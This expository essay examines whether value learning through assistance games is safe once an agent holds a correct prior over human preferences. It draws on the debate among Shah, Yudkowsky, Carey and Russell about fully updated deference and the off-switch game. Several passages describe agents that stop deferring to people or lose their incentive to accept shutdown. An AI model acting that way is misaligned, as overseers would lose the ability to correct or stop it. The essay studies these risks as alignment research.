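# Whether value learning is safe once an agent holds a correct prior over human preferences

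## The claim and the ideas behind it

Value learning is an approach to building artificial agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. The agent infers what people want from evidence, mostly what they do and say, and acts on what it has inferred instead of pursuing a goal its designer wrote down. The approach responds to the old problem that people state their goals badly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) retell a textbook case about a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly.

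Critics doubt that value learning makes an agent safe, because they expect that once the agent has learned all it can, it will stop deferring to people and pursue whatever it has concluded they want. Rohin Shah (2019), then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, replied in *Alignment Newsletter 69* that this is a problem only when the conclusion is wrong. He pointed out that an agent with a correct belief about human preferences would by that stage know that people do not like to be killed. His reply relies on assumptions that take half a dozen terms to explain, and an example set in a kitchen can introduce them.

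### Soup or curry

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the problem using a robot that helps a person prepare a meal. The robot does not know at first which meal the person wants, and the two earn reward only if they make the right one. Suppose the choice is between soup and curry.

There are then two candidate *reward functions*, rules that score outcomes by how much people want them (often called "utility functions"). One gives soup 1 point and curry 0, and the other does the reverse. The robot's *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any evidence, say one half each. Then the person takes rice out of the cupboard. The robot interprets this using its *observation model*, its assumption about how behaviour depends on preferences. Suppose the model is that people who want curry fetch rice nine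 times in ten, and people who want soup do so three times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding probability of fetching rice, giving 0.45 for curry and 0.15 for soup, then rescales the results to add up to one. The robot's *posterior*, its belief after the evidence, is therefore 75% curry and 25% soup.

To choose an action, the robot works out the *expected reward* of each option, which is the average of the scores the candidates give it, weighted by their probabilities. Curry comes to 0.75 and soup to 0.25. The robot can also ask the person which they want. If the annoyance of a question takes 0.05 off the score and the answer is always true, asking is worth 0.95, so the robot asks. If it first watches for longer and becomes 97% sure of curry, cooking curry at once is worth 0.97. Asking is still worth 0.95, so the robot cooks without asking. It checked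 with the person because it was uncertain, and it stopped once it was nearly sure, without anyone reprogramming it.

That is harmless if the person does want curry, but less so if the designer made a mistake. Suppose the designer swapped the two figures in the observation model, so that rice counts as a sign of soup. The same trip to the cupboard now leaves the robot 75% sure that the person wants soup, and every further trip makes it surer. Or suppose the prior gave curry zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability of curry would stay at zero whatever the robot saw. Researchers call a prior or an observation model *misspecified* when it is wrong in a way that the agent's own updating does not repair.

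The agent also treats whatever all the candidates have in common as settled, which bears directly on Shah's reply. If both candidates also give minus 1,000 points to any dinner that poisons the diner, the expected reward of a poisoned dinner is minus 1,000 however unsure the robot is about the menu. If neither candidate mentions poison, a toxic ingredient doesn't lower the expected reward, and being unsure about soup and curry gives no protection. It therefore matters a great deal whether all the candidates that carry any weight include general truths about people, such as their aversion to being killed.

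### The assistance game

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded Shah's centre, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the whole field of AI should move to this way of building machines. In what he calls the standard model, people supply an objective and the machine treats it as its sole purpose. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of asking someone to fetch coffee. The person asking doesn't want the other to kill somebody, empty a bank account or cross 300 miles of desert to get it, and the other person understands this without being told. In his view, the request is a small sign of a much larger structure of preferences, and a machine should treat it that way.

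In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates the three principles that sum up the proposal. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell uses "behaviour" very broadly, to include every book and film people have made and even the silence of someone who declines to answer a question.

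The *assistance game* expresses these principles mathematically. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. (Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone the machine only watches.) The game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins by drawing a starting situation and a parameter θ at random from a probability distribution P₀. The parameter θ fixes the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step both players act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function. Each therefore does best by maximising the total reward, in which later rewards may count for less. No one has to instruct the robot to learn or the human to teach, because both activities raise the reward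 they share.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person values paperclips relative to staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot's prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, the average is one half, and its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50 points, while 90 of either kind is worth 45 in expectation. Now suppose the robot sees the person make two staples, and its observation model assumes people do this only when θ is below one third. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. Making 90 staples is now worth 75 points in expectation, so the robot makes them.

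The person in this game has some reason to choose actions for what the robot will infer from them. At θ = 0.49 staples are very slightly better, and someone working alone would make two. But a robot that expects people to act as if alone would read this as a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 points to this person, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which gives up only 0.02 points. So what an action is evidence for depends on the person's whole strategy, including what the person expects the robot to infer, and a robot that is wrong about that strategy will misread even sincere behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games in general.

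Researchers are still developing the model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the frame itself, objecting that uncertainty about which utility function a person has differs from uncertainty about whether the person has one.

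The opening draw matters for Shah's reply because the true θ comes from the same distribution that the robot starts with. The robot's prior is therefore correct by construction within the game, and theorems about the game inherit that assumption. Designers of a real agent have to write P₀ themselves, and the people whose preferences it describes were not drawn from it. Russell makes a condition of this kind explicit when he writes that the robot is never worse for the human than no robot, under assumptions about the prior's "support and bias", that is, about which reward functions it gives any probability to and whether it is skewed toward the wrong ones.

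### The exchange

Russell and his colleagues had hoped that uncertainty would also solve the problem of control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argued that a machine has an incentive to accept correction because it is uncertain about its own utility function, much as the kitchen robot asks because it is unsure. Two critics challenged this idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out one objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which gives its own date as 2017. An agent that is unsure of its goal will gather evidence until it expects no further evidence to change its belief. Even if it is still uncertain, it then behaves exactly as if it had a single fixed utility function, the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities. Nobody in the debate contests this mathematics. The robot that makes 90 staples because the average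 θ is one sixth is an example, and Russell himself writes that uncertainty nobody can resolve reduces to a definite average objective. He adds that the reduction fails while the agent can still get evidence. Yudkowsky also argues that an agent able to foresee the end of its learning may resist being switched off well before then, which raises separate issues about deference.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey used small examples to show that an agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown order if a programmer's mistake gives it a wrong belief about the reward. The mistake in those examples is a sign error in the reward formula. The agent's probabilities over the unknown parameter are correct, but the formula that turns the parameter into a score is wrong. An agent can therefore hold a "correct prior" in a narrow sense and still not have the true reward function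 among its candidates. Carey adds that an erroneous prior would cause the same problem with only trivial changes to the examples. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still makes deference conditional on calibrated uncertainty (probabilities that match how often things turn out true) and on human interventions being a sufficiently rational guide to the goal, and it cites Carey for what happens otherwise.

Shah reviewed both critics in the newsletter and gave them one answer. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

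1. A fully updated agent, one that expects no further evidence to change its belief, acts to maximise expected reward under that belief.
2. If the belief is correct, then by this stage it includes the facts that humans "don't like to be killed, do like to be happy, etc."
3. Maximising expected reward under a belief that includes such facts leads to good outcomes.
4. So a fully updated agent with a correct belief leads to good outcomes, and the two criticisms have force only where the belief is wrong.

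The first step is Yudkowsky's own. According to the conclusion, the agent may stop obeying people, but this need not be a disaster if its belief is right. That depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. In step 2, "etc." covers everything else that people care about, and the step also assumes that the agent gets the facts before it does anything drastic. Step 3 assumes that the agent can carry out the maximisation properly. Shah had himself explained why that is a large assumption. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he describes trying to learn an explicit utility function good enough for a machine to pursue it better than people can, and says that even success would not be enough for safety without unlimited data and computing power. A real agent might act before its estimate has settled, or meet situations so unlike its evidence that the estimate no longer applies.

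Shah went on to say that the two criticisms are worrying when one cannot "even put a reasonable prior over the reward function", and called this "quite a strong claim". Here he had moved from a correct belief at the end of learning to a reasonable prior at the start, which does not guarantee a correct belief. The kitchen robot with the swapped figures had a reasonable prior and still grew confident of the wrong meal. Shah acknowledged that a wrong observation model could cause the same trouble as a wrong prior, and wrote elsewhere in the same issue that a model relating preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right".

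### What the two sides agree on

Yudkowsky had already granted Shah's conditional. He wrote in his article that if people knew how to specify a prior that would reliably update to their true values, aligning a superintelligence would reduce to building an agent with that prior. Its makers could tell it to improve itself as fast as it liked. The young agent would probably be cautious even while learning if they told it true facts, for example that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait a month and learn more before trying anything large. He also thought that such a prior was plausibly much simpler than a full statement of human values. Carey similarly concedes that the reassuring theorems apply if the prior and the reward function are completely free of errors.

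Yudkowsky denied that anyone had such a prior. He said that, as of 2017, every formal proposal had failed immediately, and that any prior people knew how to formalise seemed likely to end up very far from what they value. He held to this five years later in an exchange with Russell, printed in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post had given the example of a machine unsure only about which colour of paperclip people would like the universe filled with. Russell objected that a machine could reach that state only if its designers had given every other human preference a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would do. His own remedy is a prior wide enough to rule nothing out. He added that a slightly wrong prior might still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any rule anyone knew how to state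 would settle on an average far from human values once the agent stopped finding evidence worth gathering. He agreed that an agent with a perfect rule would do what people want, but said it would not let them switch it off. According to the blog's author, the two disagreed about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct.

That seems right, and it leaves anyone who means to build the agent with more to show than Yudkowsky. Shah's "strong claim" is that nobody can put a reasonable prior over reward functions. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to write one down and connect it to evidence so that updating leads to the right reward function. The builder needs an actual prior and observation model, and grounds for trusting both. The remaining dispute is therefore over whether anyone can find such a prior, what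 it would have to contain, and what to do without one.

A builder would first have to define "correct" and "safe" precisely, since a belief can be accurate on average and still contain an error that gets people killed. The builder would then have to choose which possible preferences the agent can consider, and after that work out how to give it background facts, such as people's aversion to being killed, before it first acts. An observation model has to link what people do to what they want. The agent also needs a rule for acting while it is still uncertain, and its designers must decide whether people should keep the power to switch it off even when the agent calculates that they shouldn't. Last, someone has to check whether the finished system meets the condition Shah's argument depends on.

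## Deciding what "correct" and "safe" mean

Shah replies that a correct belief leads to good outcomes, but both "correct" and "good" are vague here. Suppose a company sells kitchen robots to a million homes and advertises that they start with a correct prior. The company may mean only that the prior gives no customer's tastes a probability of zero, or that it matches the exact share of customers who prefer curry. "Safe" is also vague, since it can refer to the average dinner or the worst one.

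### Four senses of a correct prior

A prior is correct in the weakest sense if it gives the true human preferences some probability. The learning problem is then *realizable*. The agent's probability for any run of evidence is an average over the candidate preferences, weighted by the prior. If the true candidate starts with 1%, the agent's probability for what it sees is always at least a hundredth of the probability under the true candidate, however long the run. Predicting badly forever would break that limit, so the agent must eventually predict well, provided its observation model is right. At first, though, it acts mostly on the candidates that share the other 99%, and these may be terrible.

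A prior can also be *calibrated*, meaning that claims the agent gives a 90% chance turn out true 90% of the time. Calibration rules out systematic overconfidence, but it doesn't require much knowledge. If half of homes prefer curry, a robot that assigns a 50% chance to every home is perfectly calibrated, even though it knows nothing about any particular home. Good calibration overall can also hide overconfidence on a particular topic. Suppose 80% of the claims the robot gives a 90% chance are about dinner and always true, while the other 20% are about allergies and true half the time. These claims are true 90% of the time overall, but the robot is too overconfident about allergies to be trusted with them.

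In a third sense, a prior is correct if it leads to the truth given enough evidence. Statisticians call this consistency. It requires some prior probability on the truth, a correct observation model, and evidence that distinguishes the candidates. This sense is closest to Shah's reply, which concerns what the agent knows once it has finished learning, but consistency doesn't specify how long learning takes. The kitchen robot's figures for rice are nine times in ten for curry and three in ten for soup, so an evening with rice triples the odds on curry, and an evening without rice divides them by seven. If the person always wants curry, a robot that starts from even odds typically needs about six evenings to become 99% sure. A robot that starts by giving curry 1 chance in 1,000 needs about fifteen, and for the first eight or nine it still assigns soup the higher probability.

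The strongest sense has no settled name, so we can call it *exact*. An exact prior is the distribution that people's preferences actually come from, paired with an observation model that gives the actual probabilities of what people with those preferences do. For the million homes, it has the right share of curry-lovers and the right probabilities for rice. An exact prior is automatically calibrated over the whole population. It gives the true preferences some probability, and it leads to them wherever the evidence can distinguish them from the alternatives. The definition of the assistance game includes an exact prior.

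An exactly correct prior is easy to picture for a million homes, since it would match how often each set of preferences occurs among them. It is much harder to picture for humanity as a whole, because there is only one humanity and so no population whose frequencies a prior could match.

### What an exact prior guarantees

With an exact prior, no policy does better on average than maximising expected reward. The proof is short. Let e be everything the agent has observed, θ the true reward function, and R(a, θ) the reward for action a. A policy π is a rule that picks an action π(e) for every possible e. Over many draws of θ and e, its average reward is

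average(π) = Σₑ P(e) × [ Σ_θ P(θ | e) × R(π(e), θ) ]

The sum in square brackets is the agent's own expected reward for π(e), given what it has seen. For each e, an agent that maximises expected reward picks the action that makes this sum largest. Any other policy does no better for any e, and since P(e) is never negative, its total can't be higher.

The argument also covers actions that change what the agent will see later, if π is a complete plan that specifies a response to every possible event. Asking a question, waiting and handing over the decision all count as actions, so an agent with an exact prior will choose them whenever they improve the expected outcome.

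Exactness matters because P in the formula stands for both how often things happen in the world and what the agent believes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) separates the two by distinguishing the average over what actually happens after a decision from the average the decision-maker calculated beforehand. If they differ, the agent maximises the wrong sum, and the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

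In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) accepts the theorem and agrees that maximising the expectation is objectively the best strategy if the true utility function comes from the agent's distribution and that distribution also covers everything that can count as evidence. He would also accept the argument if the distribution captured someone's precise subjective uncertainty, which is one way to make sense of an exact prior over a humanity that exists only once. But he expects neither condition to hold in practice, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can explicitly use. Anyone building such an agent would have to hope that its prior was "good enough".

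### Three senses of safe

Suppose the robot is considering adding ground peanuts to the curry. In 99 homes out of 100, peanuts improve the dish by 10 points. In the other home, someone has a severe allergy, and the result is minus 500. The robot's prior is exact, so it gives the allergy a probability of 1%. Adding peanuts has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, and leaving them out is worth 0, so the robot adds them.

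This robot is safe if safety means doing well on average, and by the theorem no other policy using the same evidence could average more. It also causes 10,000 disasters in a million homes. If safety means that disaster is very unlikely, the robot has failed despite its perfectly correct belief. In a home that faces a hundred unrelated gambles of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Refusing to act whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000 would prevent this, but the robot would lose the 4.9 points.

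The conflict disappears if the robot can ask about allergies. If asking loses 1 point and the answer is always true, asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, so the robot asks and nobody gets hurt. Even if people answer wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth about 7.4 and cuts the risk of disaster to 1 in 1,000. The robot will give up to 5 points for a reliable answer, because that is the expected loss the answer prevents. If the family is asleep and waking them loses 6 points, asking is worth only 3.9, and the robot goes ahead with the peanuts without asking.

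A defender of Shah's reply could say that this is the right result. Economists derive utility scales from the gambles people would accept, so if minus 500 is the right figure, the household itself would take a 1% risk of that loss for a slightly better dinner. Anyone horrified by the outcome must think the loss should be larger. With a loss of 100,000 points, the same action has an expected value of about minus 990, so the robot doesn't use the peanuts.

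I find no flaw in that defence as a matter of decision theory, but it asks a lot of the prior.

The designer has to get a disaster's size and probability right as well as its sign, even when the probability is tiny. With a loss of 100,000, a 1 in 10,000 risk makes adding the peanuts almost exactly break even, so a robot that mistakenly estimates the risk at half its true value will add them. Averages are also less reassuring when a disaster rules out any later successes. A company can make up for one ruined dinner with many good ones, but humanity can't make up for its own extinction, so the reward function has to reflect that in the single number it assigns to extinction.

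An agent is safe in a third sense if it is open to correction, so that people can stop or redirect it even when it calculates that they shouldn't. The robot that asks about allergies can seem open in this way, but it asks to gain information and stops asking when the penalty for doing so exceeds 5. Whether designers should demand more than that is part of the off-switch problem. Shah's argument that a correct belief leads to good outcomes supports safety on average, and it supports the other two kinds only where they raise that average.

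### The optimizer's curse

So far the robot has known what each option was worth under each reward function. A real agent has to estimate these values, and it usually overestimates the option it ranks highest, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019), three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser quotes a textbook that Russell co-wrote, which puts the figure for thirty options at about 2. For an agent that compares a million plans, it would be nearly 5.

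The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate is zero on average, so the chosen option's average overestimate is at least zero.

Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that an optimizer's decisions can be sound even though the naive forecast of their results is too optimistic. For a value-learning agent, that optimism can easily lead to a bad decision, because the agent compares the forecast with the value of asking first.

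Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values average zero with variance τ², and errors have variance σ², Bayes' rule multiplies the estimate by τ² / (τ² + σ²). When both variances are 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 1.5. An agent that wrongly assumes a prior variance of 9 multiplies by 0.9 and expects 2.7. If asking first is worth 2, this agent acts without asking, whereas an agent with the right variance would ask.

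An exact prior removes the curse completely. The agent chooses from its estimates, and the posterior already takes all of them into account, so knowing which option ranked first adds no information. On average, the chosen option's true value equals what the agent expected. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in 10,000 simulated experiments of the kind companies run to test product changes. Among the experiments that passed the test for launch, the raw estimates were too high, while the Bayesian estimates were unbiased as long as the prior matched the distribution that generated the effects.

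The posterior must use all the evidence at once, as a commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out. Suppose two restaurants share a kitchen, so their food is equally good. One has a review of 3 and the other a review of 0, with both variances equal to 1 as before. The review of 3 alone gives an estimate of 1.5, which is calibrated because restaurants with that review average 1.5. But both reviews are evidence about the same kitchen, and together they give an estimate of only 1. An agent that calibrates each option separately and then picks the one with the higher estimate will still overestimate how good its choice is.

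The guarantee is also an average over many draws of the true values. Suppose all three of Smith and Winkler's options are worth zero to one particular person. The corrected estimate of the winner still averages about 0.42, half of the original 0.85, so the agent will tend to overestimate the value of its choice for this person. Underestimates for other people balance this out. That is fine for a company with a million customers, but humanity's preferences are a single draw, and an exact prior doesn't guarantee that the agent's forecasts will be right on average for that draw.

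### When nobody can vouch for the prior

After describing the Bayesian remedy, Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, here the prior and the error distribution.) Demski's essay is largely about what happens when that question has no good answer. Its subject is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal it stands for once someone optimizes hard for the measure. The optimizer's curse is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning cures the curse, but he retracts that claim in the essay.

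He argues that a Bayesian agent can never expect to be disappointed by its own lights, but that someone else may be able to predict its disappointment. Only an objectively correct prior rules this out. If the agent that assumes a variance of 9 meets a thousand options in a row with an estimate of 3, it expects 2.7 each time but gets 1.5 on average. If its prior treats every option as a fresh draw with a variance of exactly 9, it learns nothing about the next option from the thousand disappointments and expects 2.7 again. Someone who simply compared its past forecasts with the results could correct them, on average, by multiplying by five ninths.

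The natural fix is to make the agent uncertain about the variance, with 1 among the possibilities. The agent then treats its disappointments as evidence, and its forecast moves toward 1.5. Smith and Winkler suggested a layered prior like this, and Gelman and two colleagues independently proposed a similar one in 2007. But it works here because the possibilities now include the true variance. Demski regards that assumption as weaker than requiring an exactly correct prior, but still a problem. When Mudd and colleagues drew their simulated effects from a distribution with many more extreme values than the normal prior allowed, the standard Bayesian correction could do worse than no correction. Their own method, which corrects extreme results less, performed better. It also did best on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, with an average error of 1.01 thousandths, compared with 1.28 for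 the raw estimates.

Demski concludes that designers who can't assume the truth is among the candidates need a learning method that achieves calibration without that assumption. He adds that such methods guarantee calibration only eventually, and that extreme values the agent has rarely encountered remain a concern. For example, a robot can't correct its forecasts about actions that might kill everyone the way it corrects its forecasts about dinner, because nobody can compile a long record of such actions.

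Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that optimizing with a model that is accurate almost everywhere can lead to very bad decisions. In their example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, then drops sharply to zero just before the maximum. If the benefit peaks at 100 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to unlimited data has a typical error of about 6 points. But the dose with the highest predicted benefit is the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which evaluated the assignments with the same fitted model used in choosing them, reported employment gains of around 60%. So evidence that an agent's beliefs are calibrated on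 ordinary cases is only weak evidence that they are calibrated on the cases the agent will seek out.

Demski was answering Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that an agent no longer has a Goodhart problem once it properly accounts for everything its designers are unsure of. Later that year, in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong showed that the kind of uncertainty matters. In his example, a factory counts straight pieces of metal when its owners want nails. If the agent thinks the count is as likely to understate any plan's value as to overstate it, the possible errors cancel, and it maximises the count as though it had no doubts. If the agent also knows that maximising the count does more harm than carrying on as before, it will reject that plan. For example, if maximising would raise the count from 10 to 100, the agent can infer that the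 count overstates the plan's value, relative to carrying on, by more than 90 points. A commenter objected that the agent might find another plan that scores nearly as high and to which the new knowledge barely applies.

In the comments under Demski's essay, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the truth must be among the candidates, but he argued that this can be ensured by construction. He defined the utility function he wanted as the output of a procedure that takes observations of people and applies stated assumptions about how those observations bear on their values. That output is correct by definition, and it will be among the candidates if the set of possible utility functions is massive enough. Demski replied that designers may have to use a smaller set, and that people don't exactly have a utility function anyway. He expected methods that never assume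 the truth is among the candidates to produce a sturdier design, though he said he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

Armstrong's definition secures realizability, but it doesn't settle the probabilities, so it doesn't make the prior exact or even calibrated. It also shifts the risk of error into the procedure. If the stated assumptions overlook poison, the procedure will output a reward function that doesn't penalize it. That function will be the true one by definition, but people would still die of poison. The definition helps only if people would recognise the procedure's output as what they want and the set of candidates includes it.

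## Choosing which preferences the agent can consider

Before an agent sees any evidence, its designers decide which candidate reward functions it will consider. Bayes' rule can't add a candidate they left out, because one that starts with zero probability, like curry in the kitchen robot's prior, stays at zero. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) conclude in *Which Misspecifications Persist* that every such omission is permanent on the standard theory. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, the theory doesn't let the agent readjust even when its assumptions begin to look faulty.

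### When the truth is missing

Suppose the kitchen robot considers only soup and curry, but the person wants salad and fetches rice for it on half of all evenings. As before, the robot expects rice nine times in ten if the person wants curry and three times in ten if they want soup, so one evening with rice and one without together multiply the odds of curry over soup by 3/7. After ten evenings, five with rice, the odds have gone from even to (3/7)⁵, or about 1 to 69, and the robot is 98.6% sure of soup. After twenty such evenings it is 99.98% sure. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and soup, though it predicts the evidence badly, predicts it better than curry does.

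With other figures the belief never settles. Suppose the robot watches for chilli instead, and assumes that curry-lovers reach for it two evenings in three and soup-lovers one in three. The salad-lover reaches for it at random, half the time. Each evening with chilli doubles the odds of curry, and each evening without it halves them. When one kind of evening outnumbers the other by seven, the robot is 99% sure of the corresponding dish. This first happens after 49 evenings on average, but the lead is certain to keep reversing, so the robot will alternate forever between being nearly certain of curry and nearly certain of soup.

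Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe this endless oscillation in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. They point out that a weaker limit on bad predictions still holds when the truth is not among the agent's candidates, since the agent never predicts much worse than the best of them. But its estimates of latent variables, which are quantities it infers and never observes, may still be bad. A person's reward function is a latent variable, so the robot can predict trips to the cupboard about as well as its candidates allow and still be wrong about what the person wants for dinner.

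So far the robot has only watched. Once it acts on its belief, its actions also determine what evidence it sees. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyzed an agent with two actions and two candidate models, both of which are wrong. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means that at each step it picks a model at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true.

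In a hypothetical case, the robot serves curry or soup and the diner rates each meal out of ten. The robot expects a curry-lover to give curry 10 and soup 5, and a soup-lover to give curry 4 and soup 10. The real diner, who would prefer salad, gives curry 8 and soup 9 on average. Serving curry makes the robot more confident that the diner loves curry, because 8 is closer to 10 than to 4. Serving soup makes it more confident that the diner loves soup, because 9 is closer to 10 than to 5. The robot eventually becomes certain of one or the other, and which one depends partly on chance. It may therefore serve curry forever to someone who likes soup better.

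Now suppose the robot expects each type of diner to rate their favourite dish 10 and the other dish 5, but the real diner rates curry 7 and soup 6. The 7 for curry is closer to what a soup-lover would give, and the 6 for soup is closer to what a curry-lover would give. Serving either dish therefore produces evidence that the diner prefers the other, so the robot keeps switching and serves the worse dish some of the time. According to Dai and colleagues' analysis, when the models recommend different actions, the belief is sure to settle on the better-fitting model only if that model fits better whichever action the agent takes. With many wrong candidates, they expect the belief usually to narrow to one or a few of them.

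### How wide to make the set

The easiest choice is a short list written by hand. The designer can read every candidate, and the robot can update its probabilities almost instantly. But the list can include only preferences the designer thought of. The machine that is unsure only about which colour of paperclip people want has such a list.

According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. To make this manageable, Russell suggests an expandable hierarchy, in which the agent starts with fairly simple hypotheses and moves to a larger set when they explain the data badly. The largest set might be a universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

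The salad-lover example shows how an expansion could work. After 100 evenings, 50 of them with rice, the robot is almost certain that the person wants soup. But soup predicts only about 30 evenings with rice, more than four standard deviations below the actual number, so the robot has good reason to look further. It adds the hypothesis that the person wants salad and fetches rice half the time. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the usual way to add a new model, which is to give it a prior probability and recalculate. The 100 evenings favour salad over soup by about 6,100 to 1, so even a prior of 1% gives salad a posterior probability of about 98%.

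The designer has to add a test of how badly the current candidate reward functions are doing, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine when to expand the list. This test detects only errors that make predictions wrong. In a home where nobody has ever come across poison, reward functions that ignore poison may predict every dinner perfectly. The robot then has no reason to expand its list before it first has to decide whether to use a toxic ingredient.

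*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) takes a related approach with language models. Its method, GOOD, keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language and revises the set of goals during a conversation. In three kinds of open-ended task, GOOD followed people's preferences better than systems that used the conversation without tracking goals explicitly. However, it can consider only the goals that its language model proposes.

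With a universal prior, nobody has to propose hypotheses. In the best-known version, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing coins. A program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every program gets some weight and shorter ones get more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains how this handles a hypothesis that someone thinks of late. The hypothesis gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, and the agent then updates on all the old evidence. If salad takes 20 more bits to express than soup, it starts with about a millionth of soup's weight. The evidence from the cupboard favours salad by about 9% per evening, so salad catches up after about 160 evenings.

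A universal prior is easy to describe, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Designers would have to approximate it, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of reaching the truth. The argument uses Hilary Putnam's result that every prior a computer can calculate gives zero probability to some hypothesis a computer can also calculate. Given any program that predicts a string of zeros and ones, we can build a string by always adding the digit to which the program gives the lower probability. Another program can generate this string by running the first one. But the first program gives each new digit at most a 50% chance, however long the string gets. If its prior probability for this pattern were above zero, it would eventually predict the string well, so that probability must be zero.

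Therefore, no real machine can fully satisfy Russell's rule against zero probabilities. This may not matter much in a kitchen, since people don't choose meals to defeat a particular prediction program. But any prior a designer chooses will make some assumptions about what people are like.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove every difficulty either. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises reward under the Solomonoff prior. Demski and Garrabrant report that all existing proofs that it acts well assume the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. An agent that is part of the world it models also has to predict people who are predicting it. If a person and a robot each try to predict the other's next move by simulating the other, neither simulation finishes. Researchers have found a mathematical way to avoid this loop, but agents based on it need unlimited computing power.

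Shah thought Russell's hierarchy could work in principle, but worried that in practice it might take too much computation, and found it unclear how it would handle preferences that change. If the kitchen robot watches a curry-lover for 100 evenings and the person then switches to soup for good, the robot typically needs about 77 more evenings to consider soup as likely as curry. The designer could add hypotheses in which tastes change, one for each possible date and new taste, but this makes the computation harder.

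Changing preferences also raise the question of which ones the agent should serve. Russell asks whether an agent should act on people's current preferences even if it knows they will change, and suggests that it might learn which changes people find acceptable. The agent may also cause the change. Russell argues that social media algorithms have pushed users towards more extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows preferences to change but fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences them.

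### When the agent's concepts differ from ours

The programs in a universal prior predict observations, and they needn't contain any part that represents what a person wants. A commenter on Shah's newsletter challenged Shah's reply on this point. People predict each other by thinking about beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. The commenter suggested that an agent might find a stranger model that predicts people at least as well but attributes undesirable values to the other player in the assistance game. "Human" and "killed" might not be natural categories in that model, so we couldn't assume the agent already knows that humans don't like to be killed.

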